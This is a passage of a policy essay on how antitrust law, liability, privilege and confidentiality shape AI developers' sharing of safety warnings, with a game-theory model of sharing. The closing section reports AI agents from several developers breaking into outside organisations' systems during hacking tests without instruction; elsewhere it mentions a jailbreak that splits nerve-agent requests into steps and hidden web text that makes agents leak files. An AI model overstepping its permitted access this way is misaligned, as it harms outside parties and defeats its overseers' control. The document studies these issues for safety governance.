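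A court may soon have to consider a case of this type. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and asked to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Most of the evidence dates from 12 September, when Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and the heads of the other companies publicly agreed with it. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, but argue in their complaint that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). This argument is close to the holding in the engineers' case.

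The legal theory is stronger than the known facts. Chief executives who praise an essay have not obviously agreed on anything, and Amodei asked for government help in the essay because he thought some forms of coordination were legally difficult. The subscribers must also show that they lost something. In a separate case this year, a federal judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available, according to Legal 500. AI subscribers would have similar trouble proving what models they would otherwise have had. But the suit will cost the companies money even if they win, and their lawyers will take it into account the next time somebody proposes a joint meeting.

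### Existing tools and their limits

Companies have previously sought reassurance about sharing warnings. In 2014 the DOJ and the FTC found that some firms were reluctant to share information about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies issued a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement covered technical material, such as attack signatures, and distinguished it from information about prices, output and business plans.

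The statement is a good guide to how the agencies would probably view sharing a jailbreak's signature. But the agencies wrote it for ordinary cyberattacks, and it doesn't help with a joint delay. It also describes only how two federal agencies intend to enforce the law, so a judge in a private suit may find it persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act a year after the statement to give companies firmer protection, but that law doesn't cover most dangers specific to AI models.

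The National Cooperative Research and Production Act helps companies that set up a formal joint venture for research, production or standards. Courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the DOJ and the FTC, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual losses instead of triple damages. But as Schnabel and Crane point out, researchers who discover a flaw and want to tell a rival the same day have no written venture to report to the agencies. The Act might better suit SAFA, the planned standards body, but it protects standards bodies only if their procedures are open and balanced, and this protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part.

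A company can describe a planned exchange to the DOJ and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. The process often takes months, which is too slow for reporting an urgent flaw but acceptable for an exchange that will run for years. The DOJ normally publishes the request and its answer, so the company must describe the arrangement without revealing anything dangerous. The letter doesn't prevent private or state lawsuits.

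Companies lost another source of reassurance in December 2024, when the DOJ and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines, issued in 2000, did not mention AI, but they explained how the agencies analysed joint projects. They also described "safety zones" in which the agencies would rarely object, including one for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The six FMF members would probably have been far too large to qualify. The withdrawal may therefore have hurt small developers more, since they were more likely to qualify and have less money for lawyers.

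The agencies have asked for public comments on replacing the guidelines, and several think tanks, including RAND, urged them to address AI security. In September 2026 Stanley Woodward, the Associate Attorney General then running the Antitrust Division, indicated that the DOJ was considering guidance. As of early December 2026 the department does not appear to have issued any.

### The dispute over a waiver

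In his September essay, Amodei went beyond asking for guidance and wanted the government to mediate discussions between companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He wanted developers in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits to development. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain rate would need to pass specified tests before its developer went further. The limits might also apply to computing power and the use of AI to improve AI. These measures would restrict how companies develop their products, so Amodei had good reason to think the restrictions would need government support.

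Three days later OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that his company didn't need a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. He compared their work to cooperation between airlines, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The comparison fits sharing warnings and writing standards well, but fits slowing AI development poorly. When the US government wanted airlines to discuss cutting flights at crowded airports, Congress passed a law in 2003 that let the transport secretary call the meetings.

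Lehane and Amodei may therefore both be right, because they were talking about different kinds of cooperation. The same is true of many others in the dispute. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The waiver in Amodei's essay is much narrower, and officials who reject the broad exemption may have no objection to most of it.

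Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's Republican chairman, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the largest companies could use the two together to keep smaller rivals out. His Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous or unvetted products and contain no exemption for AI. In her view, a company that releases an unsafe model should answer for it in court, and companies can obey the law without permission to collude.

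Woodward also thought that existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety, and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a specific concern. A meeting is useful for a company that wants a view on a planned information exchange, but it gives less protection than a business review letter, and neither binds a subscriber who sues.

Kanter went further than Woodward, arguing that AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. That is true of many safeguards, since a developer can fix its own filters on its own. It is less convincing where a careful company loses customers to a careless one. Schnabel and Crane describe this as a collective-action problem, in which every company would accept more time for testing if the others did too, but none wants to go first. A legal requirement on all developers would solve the problem without an agreement between them. Khan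 and Kanter can reasonably prefer that solution, but President Trump had rejected AI guardrails in September, and Congress had passed no such requirement by early December.

Schnabel and Crane want Congress to protect collaboration by statute. They argue that in-house lawyers can't simply tell engineers to call a competitor, because antitrust analysis depends too much on the facts of each case. They say agency guidance would still leave companies exposed to private and state lawsuits. They also note that employees of leading developers often blame antitrust law for the lack of collaboration in off-the-record discussions.

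That evidence is hard to weigh. Antitrust law is a convenient excuse for a company that would rather not help its rivals, and Schnabel and Crane accept that competition and personal rivalries may play a part. They also have an interest in the outcome, since the institute they work through drafted an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors of the current bill. Their claim that US companies are not collaborating to stop distillation goes too far, since Bloomberg reported in April that three of them were exchanging information about it. The claim is more plausible if it refers only to joint countermeasures.

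In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from a panel of antitrust experts on whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI abilities should get special protection. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance, and several suggested business review letters. One objected even to letting agencies excuse harm to competition because an agreement made the public safer. This expert said that the engineers' case arguably forbids this and that companies would soon offer other social benefits as excuses. The expert preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can change guidance more easily as the technology develops.

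The Chamber asked only about slowing down, so we can't tell much from the panel's answers about what its members would think of a law protecting the exchange of jailbreaks. There is much less to fear from such a law. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

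Companies outside the leading group worry about exclusion. Gomez's "cartel" complaint was about SAFA, but an antitrust waiver would make this fear more serious by removing one of the laws a smaller company could use to fight exclusion. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, compares safety rules that favour established AI companies to a drug approval process designed by big pharmaceutical firms to keep out generic medicines.

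A company has used a safety code against a competitor before. In the 1970s, the dominant maker of a boiler safety device had an employee on a committee that interpreted an engineering society's safety code. He helped produce an interpretation suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe, and the dominant company's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying that device. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*. Any exemption for AI safety should let victims of similar conduct sue.

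### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 23 July 2026. Banks described it as a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" for sharing threat information and coordinating defences (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). That description fits half of the exemption, which would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI.

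Both halves apply only to listed risks. These include theft or distillation of a model by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security, and substantial help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. The list also covers serious disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control over a model, AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers, and some kinds of unauthorised access. A jailbreak that helped only ordinary fraudsters would probably not be covered, although sharing information about it would very likely be lawful anyway.

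Companies would have to act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing such a risk, which the bill defines to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of the action serves any other purpose. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they met this test and acted in good faith. Companies that received information would also need internal controls to prevent its use for anything else.

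| | Jailbreak signature | Scores and launch date | Joint delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law in December 2026 | Very likely lawful | Warning probably lawful; date hard to justify | Probably unlawful, whatever the motive |
| EU law | Very likely lawful | Date may restrict competition by object | Probably unlawful unless the companies can prove the exemption |
| Banks–Schiff bill | Protected if it concerns a listed risk | Protected only as far as the details serve to reduce a listed risk | Protected for a listed risk, after written notice to the DOJ |

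The purpose test is strict enough to cause problems for the bill's supporters. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) presents distillation as a main reason for the bill. But a company that fights this kind of copying protects its revenue as well as national security. A plaintiff could argue that revenue was a substantial part of the purpose, so cautious lawyers might still advise engineers not to contact competitors.

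The rules for joint delays are looser in some respects. Companies would have to tell the DOJ in writing which risk concerned them and how they planned to limit development or release. They would not have to wait for an answer, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The notice would stay secret, so subscribers and smaller rivals might never learn that an agreement existed. The bill states that its protection for information sharing doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up markets, but it doesn't apply that list to joint delays. A boycott disguised as a delay should still fail the purpose test, but a victim would have to learn of the agreement before challenging it.

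The DOJ could ask a court to stop an arrangement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the arrangement was likely to increase the listed risks overall. Schnabel and Crane think these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. That would be true if the DOJ examined every notice carefully, but the bill doesn't require it to. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by requiring a short waiting period, an end date for each delay and a public summary after the delay ended. It could also pass the protection for sharing information separately, since few people in the dispute object to it.

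### Whether the carve-out survived in the defence bill

The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action on the bill, S. 5105, after its introduction. The bill's supporters instead tried to attach its wording to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Representative Bob Latta had already filed an amendment with similar wording on 18 June, according to the House Rules Committee (2026). It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment.

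The press accounts from September conflict. On 15 September, Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that the legislation had been folded into the defence bill. Two days later, Semafor's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured the exemption earlier in the year, before negotiations. Bloomberg's wording suggests that the exemption was still in the bill, but Gold's leaves this unclear. Both reports could be accurate if they described different drafts, because the House and the Senate each write their own version.

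Neither account shows what the final law will contain. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, eight days after a Senate vote to begin debate failed. By mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate a joint text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. On 1 December Lau and colleagues reported that lawmakers were still arguing over what to add, particularly restrictions on chip exports. In early December 2026 the antitrust carve-out was not law and no public final text showed whether it had survived, so developers should plan as if they don't have it.

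### Running an exchange under the present law

A developer can reduce its antitrust risk by having lawyers approve a standard form for safety warnings before anything urgent happens. The form would have fields for the type of flaw, how to reproduce it, how serious it is and what might fix it. An engineer who fills in only those fields could then send a warning the same day. The form should leave out prices, customers' names, computing budgets, launch dates and general test scores. If a rival needs to know which accounts were behind an attack, a lawyer can review that request separately.

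Each company that receives a warning should decide on its own how to respond and keep a short record of its reasons. If two companies both postpone a release after the same warning, those records will be the best evidence that they didn't agree to do so. The exchange should also publish clear conditions for joining and send urgent warnings to non-members that run similar models. These steps make it harder for an excluded company to argue that members withheld safety information to gain an advantage.

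A business review letter is worth requesting for a long-running exchange, even if the answer takes months. Meeting organisers should circulate an agenda beforehand and have an antitrust lawyer present. If someone brings up launch dates, the others should object, have their objection recorded, and leave if the discussion continues, because a court may treat silence as agreement.

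## Liability, confidentiality and the commercial cost of sharing

A safety warning can hurt the company that sends it even if an antitrust lawyer has approved it. If an engineer writes down that a safeguard fails, a plaintiff or regulator may later obtain the document.

### How a warning becomes evidence

Suppose a developer's testers find in March that its model gives usable advice on making a nerve agent if the user splits the request into small steps. One of its engineers sends a description of the method to five rivals. In June someone uses the method to injure 20 people, who sue the developer.

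In a US civil suit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, a process called discovery. The victims' lawyers would ask for everything the developer wrote about the flaw, including the March warning, and could subpoena the five rivals for their copies. The developer's confidentiality agreement with its rivals wouldn't prevent this, although a judge can restrict who sees a sensitive document.

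A warning shared three months before anyone was hurt would prove that the developer knew of the danger at that time. A company that knew of a risk and did nothing about it will struggle to show that it took reasonable care. In many states, a jury can also award punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses, if the company consciously ignored a danger. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto, partly because Ford's own crash tests had shown that the car's fuel tank was vulnerable.

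Federal courts don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, because that would discourage repairs. No equivalent rule protects a warning that a company sent to competitors before the accident.

Still, silence protects the developer less than it might seem, because the testers' notes are also open to discovery and victims could probably use them to prove what the company knew, even if it sent no warning. A prompt warning and a prompt fix would also help the company argue that it behaved responsibly. The developer runs the greatest risk when it tells its rivals about a flaw and then leaves its own model unrepaired.

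A company that receives a warning also takes on some risk. If it does nothing and its model later gives the harmful advice described in the warning, victims can use the dated warning as evidence that the company knew. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that engineers never open such messages. An exchange can reduce this temptation by requiring each member to record how it tested the flaw and what it decided, because a reasoned decision is easier to defend than a failure to read the warning.

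### Privilege and public records

Companies often involve lawyers in investigations because attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, and a company usually loses it by showing the communication to outsiders. Some courts make an exception for parties with a common legal interest, but two competitors who both want safer models may share only a commercial interest. Most federal appeals courts have refused to let a company show a privileged document to a government agency and then withhold it from plaintiffs.

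Separate rules protect material that a company prepares for a lawsuit, but they don't cover reports the company would have needed anyway. After hackers stole data from the bank Capital One in 2019, the security firm Mandiant investigated under the direction of the bank's lawyers. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it. The court reasoned that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit, and noted that the bank had given copies to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

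A developer can reduce the legal risk of sharing a safety warning by writing two documents. Engineers write a short factual warning for other companies, assuming a court may read it. Lawyers write a separate internal analysis of the company's legal exposure. If the company combines the two, it could lose privilege over the legal advice or delay the warning while lawyers argue about it.

Information given to a government agency can also become public through a freedom of information request. US federal law exempts confidential commercial information, and in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) the Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use. A company now has a strong claim to the exemption if it normally keeps the information private and the agency has promised to do the same. The company should get that promise in writing before briefing officials. Foreign and state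 agencies follow their own rules, so the promise should name every agency that will receive the briefing.

### The FTC inquiry

The FTC enforces consumer protection law as well as antitrust law, and in 2026 it began collecting documents about safety failures at AI companies. On 14 October it sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Explaining civil investigative demand* (Rijo, 2026) describes these as orders issued before any lawsuit to compel documents, written answers or testimony. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and run to about 50 pages for each company.

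The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers, so it has a reason to compare their marketing with their internal safety documents. Investigators could find, for example, that a company told customers its filters reliably block dangerous requests and in the same month told rivals that a simple trick defeats them. A company can best protect itself by making its public claims as careful as its private ones.

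On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but didn't name them. The same day, Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. By 4 November the FTC had announced no legal action against Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

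A senior FTC official told Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry also included METR, the evaluator that both companies used to analyse incidents, according to Infobae. On the same day, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) cited CBS News as reporting that the agency planned to request information from METR. But the October demands went only to Anthropic and OpenAI, with demands to third parties to follow, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. By early November, no public report had confirmed that METR had received a demand.

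METR's position shows a weakness in relying on independent evaluators to carry information between companies. A regulator can conveniently seek several developers' internal records from one evaluator that has read them. Developers might respond by showing evaluators less or forbidding them to keep copies. The FTC has a legitimate interest in what happened, especially when a company's agents harm outsiders, so a complete exemption for evaluators would go too far. Requiring the agency to ask the developer first would give evaluators some protection without hiding the evidence.

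Informal contact isn't any safer. In a separate inquiry into personalised pricing, the FTC defined "document" to include chats, direct messages and material in AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to The National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. Under such a definition, investigators could obtain an engineer's message to a friend at a rival company as readily as a formal submission.

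State governments are another source of legal risk. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October for allegedly breaking consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its share offering documents that people could sue it over harm its models cause and that it may not be able to insure itself adequately. A company that has to pay damages itself has more reason to worry that the safety information it shares could be used as evidence against it.

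### What the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects

Congress dealt with a similar fear about ordinary cyberattacks in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and with the federal government.

A company that follows the conditions of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gets an antitrust exemption and protection from lawsuits over the sharing. The shared information is exempt from federal and state public records laws, and the company doesn't lose privilege or trade secret protection by sharing it. Federal agencies may use the information only for limited purposes, mainly cybersecurity. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists these protections. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*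 (2026), the Act also overrides conflicting state laws, and companies consider this essential to avoiding costly litigation.

The Act creates no duty to act on a warning about a flaw, which should reassure recipients. But it doesn't protect a company's own records of that flaw from disclosure, so people harmed by a model could still obtain the company's internal test results.

The sender must first remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. To be protected from lawsuits when sharing with the government, it must normally use the Department of Homeland Security's channel. A developer that emails a report of a flaw to CAISI may therefore lack that protection, even if the flaw is clearly a cybersecurity matter.

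The main limit is the Act's definition of a threat, which covers attempts to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or the data on it. A person can persuade a model to give dangerous instructions for growing a pathogen without breaking into the system, disrupting it or leaking data.

| Safety information | Covered by the 2015 Act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
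| Addresses and malware of hackers attacking a developer | Yes | These are ordinary threat indicators |
| Method used to steal model weights | Yes | The theft breaches the confidentiality of stored data |
| Hidden text on a web page that makes an agent leak a user's files | Probably | The text defeats a control that protects data |
| Jailbreak that produces advice on biological weapons | Probably not | The harm comes from the answer, not from damage to a system |
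| Account patterns of people copying a model | Unclear | Conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service doesn't count, but using stolen accounts might |
| Scores on biology or hacking tests | No | A score describes an ability, not an attack |
| A model that deceives its developer | Probably not, unless it also breaks into a system | Deception alone isn't an attack on a system |

The Act therefore protects much of the threat information that FMF members exchange, but much less of their information about capabilities. It protects information about some vulnerabilities, but probably not about the jailbreaks that cause the most concern. A lawyer could argue that a model's safety training is itself a security control and that any jailbreak defeats it. A court might accept this argument, but it has not been tested.

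### The expiry on 11 December 2026

Congress originally set the Act to expire after ten years. It lapsed on 1 October 2025 during a government shutdown, returned in November, lapsed briefly again in early 2026 and then ran to 30 September. A stopgap funding law extended it to 11 December 2026.

Section 1706 of the House of Representatives' annual defence bill would extend the Act much further, through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. It would also add a definition of AI and require the government to be able to share threat indicators in real time. Defining AI wouldn't by itself bring weapons jailbreaks under the Act, because the Act's definition of a threat leaves them out.

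On 1 November, 35 business associations urged Congress to keep Section 1706 in the final defence bill. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, has blocked a long-term renewal because he wants to address free speech concerns first, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Industry groups told Congress that Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, also depends on the Act.

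According to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine expected in November that Congress would settle the defence bill and defence spending together, which made a quick result less likely. As of early December 2026, neither the long extension nor another short one appeared to have become law, so the Act was still due to expire on 11 December.

A lapse might change less than the industry groups fear. The October 2025 lapse seems to have had a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. It was short, and many companies probably expected Congress to restore the Act, as it did. Information shared while the Act is in force also stays protected after it expires. A developer can prepare by sending anything urgent before the deadline and having its lawyers decide now which kinds of warning it would still send without the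 Act.

### Secrets a developer can't freely share

Even without any threat of a lawsuit, a developer may hold information that it has promised or is obliged to keep private.

Trade secret law protects valuable information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that openly publishes how its filters work loses that protection, and rivals may then copy the design. It can usually keep the protection if it shares the information under a confidentiality agreement instead. It can also share a flaw without the method used to find it, for example by sending 50 prompts that defeat a filter but not the automatic system that generated them. A rival can fix its own filter with the prompts alone, although it would learn more from the system.

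Privacy law restricts what a developer can reveal about its users. A conversation that shows someone planning an attack may also contain a name, a medical condition or an employer's documents. European data protection law allows some disclosure for security purposes but requires the sender to share no more than necessary. US law on stored communications may also apply, though how far it covers chatbots is unsettled. Developers usually avoid these problems by writing a new prompt that uses the same technique and discarding the original conversation.

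Redaction doesn't help when a rival needs to identify the account. The developer could instead convert the user's email address into a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for a given address. The rival hashes its own customers' addresses and looks for a match, and sees only codes for anyone else. But a recipient can hash millions of likely addresses and compare the results with the codes, so the codes still need to be kept confidential. It is safer for a trusted intermediary to receive both lists and report only the matches.

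Contracts often promise customers that nobody else will see their data, but a developer can reserve the right in advance to disclose evidence of serious misuse. Business customers may also pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations. After an incident on such a service, the developer can share little more than the patterns its automatic filters detected at the time.

Contracts can also stop employees from speaking out. In 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and released former employees from it. US trade secret law allows workers to reveal secrets in confidence to officials in order to report a suspected violation of law, but many safety failures don't break any law.

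Classified information causes the opposite problem, because the government holds it and the developer needs it. An official who knows why an answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon often can't explain this to an engineer who lacks security clearance. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) found a way round this in 2025. The agency couldn't share its classified tests and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that was safe to release, and Anthropic used it to generate artificial conversations. The filter they built from this material caught about 95% of the dangerous artificial conversations with no false alarms, though it may do less well on real ones.

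Anonymous submission helps with some of these problems but works poorly among six companies, whose engineers can often recognise one another's models from the examples. An intermediary can remove the sender's name and rewrite the examples in a standard form. The FTC's interest in METR suggests that regulators will ask intermediaries for their files, so the intermediary should then delete whatever it no longer needs, as NASA does when it returns the identifying part of a pilot's report. This deletion must be a fixed routine, since deleting files after an investigation begins can be a crime.

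### Why companies prefer to receive

Economists studied the incentives to share security information long before companies began exchanging jailbreaks. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, models firms that can learn from one another's spending on security. Sharing lets each firm get the same protection for less money, so all of them can gain. But each firm then spends less on its own security and is tempted to use the others' information without contributing any. Without some extra incentive, sharing breaks down and firms invest too little in security.

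Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose were more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, sharing encourages firms to spend more on security technology, and it is worth more in industries where customers can easily switch between products, a fairly good description of frontier AI. Neither model was about AI, so it is unclear which applies better to AI developers. A developer that receives rivals' jailbreaks might cut its own testing team, as the 2003 model suggests, or it might invest in better filters because it has better data to train them on. An exchange could find out which happens by asking members how their safety spending has changed.

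A simple game shows the temptation to withhold safety information. Suppose two developers each find one flaw a month that also affects the other. Warning the rival leaves the finder 2 units worse off, through legal work, embarrassment and lost advantage, and leaves the rival 5 units better off by preventing harm. These numbers are illustrative.

| | Rival shares | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
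| **Firm shares** | Firm gains 3, rival gains 3 | Firm loses 2, rival gains 5 |
| **Firm stays silent** | Firm gains 5, rival loses 2 | Both get 0 |

If the exchange happens only once, each firm gains 2 more by staying silent, whatever the other does. Both therefore stay silent and get nothing, although each would have gained 3 if both had shared.

If the exchange continues, a firm that stays silent also loses the benefits of later sharing. Let *d* be the chance that the exchange continues for another month, and suppose that each firm stops sharing for good once the other has stayed silent. A firm that stays silent saves 2 now but gives up 3 in every later month. The expected number of later months is *d*/(1 − *d*), so a firm does at least as well by sharing if 3*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 2, which requires *d* to be at least 0.4. Sharing isn't guaranteed even then, because two firms that expect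 silence from each other will both stay silent.

Sharing can be stable when the chance that the exchange continues is at least the sender's cost divided by the rival's benefit. Suppose the benefit is 5 and the cost is 2, which gives a threshold of 0.4. If the risk of lawsuits doubles the cost to 4, the threshold rises to 0.8. If legal protection halves the cost to 1, it falls to 0.2. Protecting warnings from misuse can therefore make sharing stable even if it doesn't make anyone more generous.

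A sender may also benefit from its rival's safety. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If preventing a rival's accident is worth 1 to the sender, its net cost falls from 2 to 1. If it is worth more than 2, the sender should share even in a one-off exchange. But customers may leave a rival after an accident, which would give the sender a reason to keep quiet.

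### When silence proves nothing

The calculation so far assumes that each firm can tell when the other has withheld information. In practice, neither can distinguish a competitor that hid a flaw from one that found none.

Suppose each firm finds a flaw in a given month with probability *q*, and neither can see what the other found. If they stop sharing for good after any month in which either reports nothing, sharing can last only if *d* is at least 0.4/*q*². This threshold is 0.4 when *q* = 1, about 0.49 when *q* = 0.9, and about 0.82 when *q* = 0.7. When *q* is below about 0.63, the rule can't support sharing at all, because a firm will probably soon have a month with nothing to report, and the future benefit of the exchange is then too small to give either firm enough reason to share.

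The firms could use a more forgiving rule and stop sharing only after a month in which neither submits a flaw. That rule works even if each firm finds a flaw only half the time, but *d* then has to be at least 0.89, because a firm that hides a flaw goes unpunished whenever its rival submits one. If an independent auditor could confirm whether a firm that submitted nothing had found nothing, the threshold for the same firms would drop to 0.57.

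An evaluator with access to a company's internal test results could confirm each month, without revealing any flaw, that the company had submitted everything that met the exchange's criteria. A cheaper method is to require a named manager to sign a statement when the company has nothing to report. Some managers might sign carelessly, but few would want to sign something they knew to be false. The FMF hasn't said whether it uses either method.

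### Safety research that companies don't publish

Nobody outside AI companies can count the safety studies they withhold, so the evidence comes from leaks, former employees and occasional admissions. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier developers, mostly from OpenAI, wrote in an open letter that AI companies hold substantial private information about their systems' risks and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. The letter didn't identify particular findings.

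In April 2025, current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company had made it harder to publish research and had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. They said it had held back research that made its Gemini models look bad, and had blocked a paper on ChatGPT vulnerabilities because the paper might look like an attack on a rival. A person close to the company replied that it doesn't block papers on security flaws, and that it publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. Outsiders would need to see the rejected papers to decide between these conflicting accounts.

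Fear of legal discovery can change what researchers write down, as a case outside frontier AI shows. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported on documents that current and former Meta employees had given to Congress about research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta's lawyers had begun screening sensitive studies after an earlier leak embarrassed the company. Guidance to researchers suggested that they involve lawyers so that legal privilege would protect their communications, and that they describe findings in vaguer terms. Meta called the allegations a misleading selection of examples and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022.

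Companies can also withhold a working safeguard. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had developed a highly accurate way to mark text written by ChatGPT so that software could detect it, and had debated releasing it for about two years. In a company survey, nearly a third of loyal users said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text and a rival's product didn't. OpenAI also said that people could get round the method and that it might stigmatise those who write English as a second language. Google DeepMind published its own method two months later and released the code, so commercial risk doesn't always prevent publication.

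Developers have good reasons to keep some findings private. A paper that explains how to defeat a biological weapons filter helps attackers at once, while the developers who read it need time to respond. Safety research can also make models more capable. Training models on human preferences began partly as a safety technique and helped turn raw language models into popular products such as ChatGPT. A developer might reasonably worry that publishing a similar advance would speed up less careful rivals. In 2023, OpenAI cited both competition and safety to explain why its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method.

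These reasons justify limiting who sees a finding but rarely justify telling no one. A developer can send a dangerous jailbreak to the FMF or UK AISI without publishing it, and can describe a failed safeguard without revealing how it trained the model. The competitive argument for withholding information is weakest for negative results, such as a monitoring method that didn't work. These give a rival little commercial help, but they can stop it from relying on the same method.

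A company can make its publication decisions easier to check by keeping a list of the safety studies it has withheld, with the reason and a review date for each. An outside evaluator could then report how many were withheld for each reason, such as whether publication would be dangerous, help competitors, or embarrass the company. The evaluator would need access to the studies themselves, since a company is unlikely to admit that it withheld one to avoid embarrassment.

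## Whether warnings travelled between organisations in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from at least four developers broke into outside organisations' systems, mostly during tests of how well the agents could hack. Nobody had told them to attack those organisations. Several of the companies later published dates, so outsiders can compare when each organisation learned of a danger. Long gaps would suggest stovepiping, in which knowledge stays inside one organisation or channel.

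Four questions help in judging how well warnings travelled in 2026: how many of the affected or exposed organisations each warning reached, how long it took, whether recipients learned enough to check their own systems, and whether they then acted.

### The dates

Most of the dates below come from the organisations themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three breaches. OpenAI (2026) published a first notice about the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, followed on 26 August by a technical report with a detailed timeline. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the institute's own case. The dates for Meta and Google come from the press, mainly Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) and ANI's *Google’s Gemini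 breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*.

| Case | Intrusion | Discovery | Notice to victim | Notice to government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
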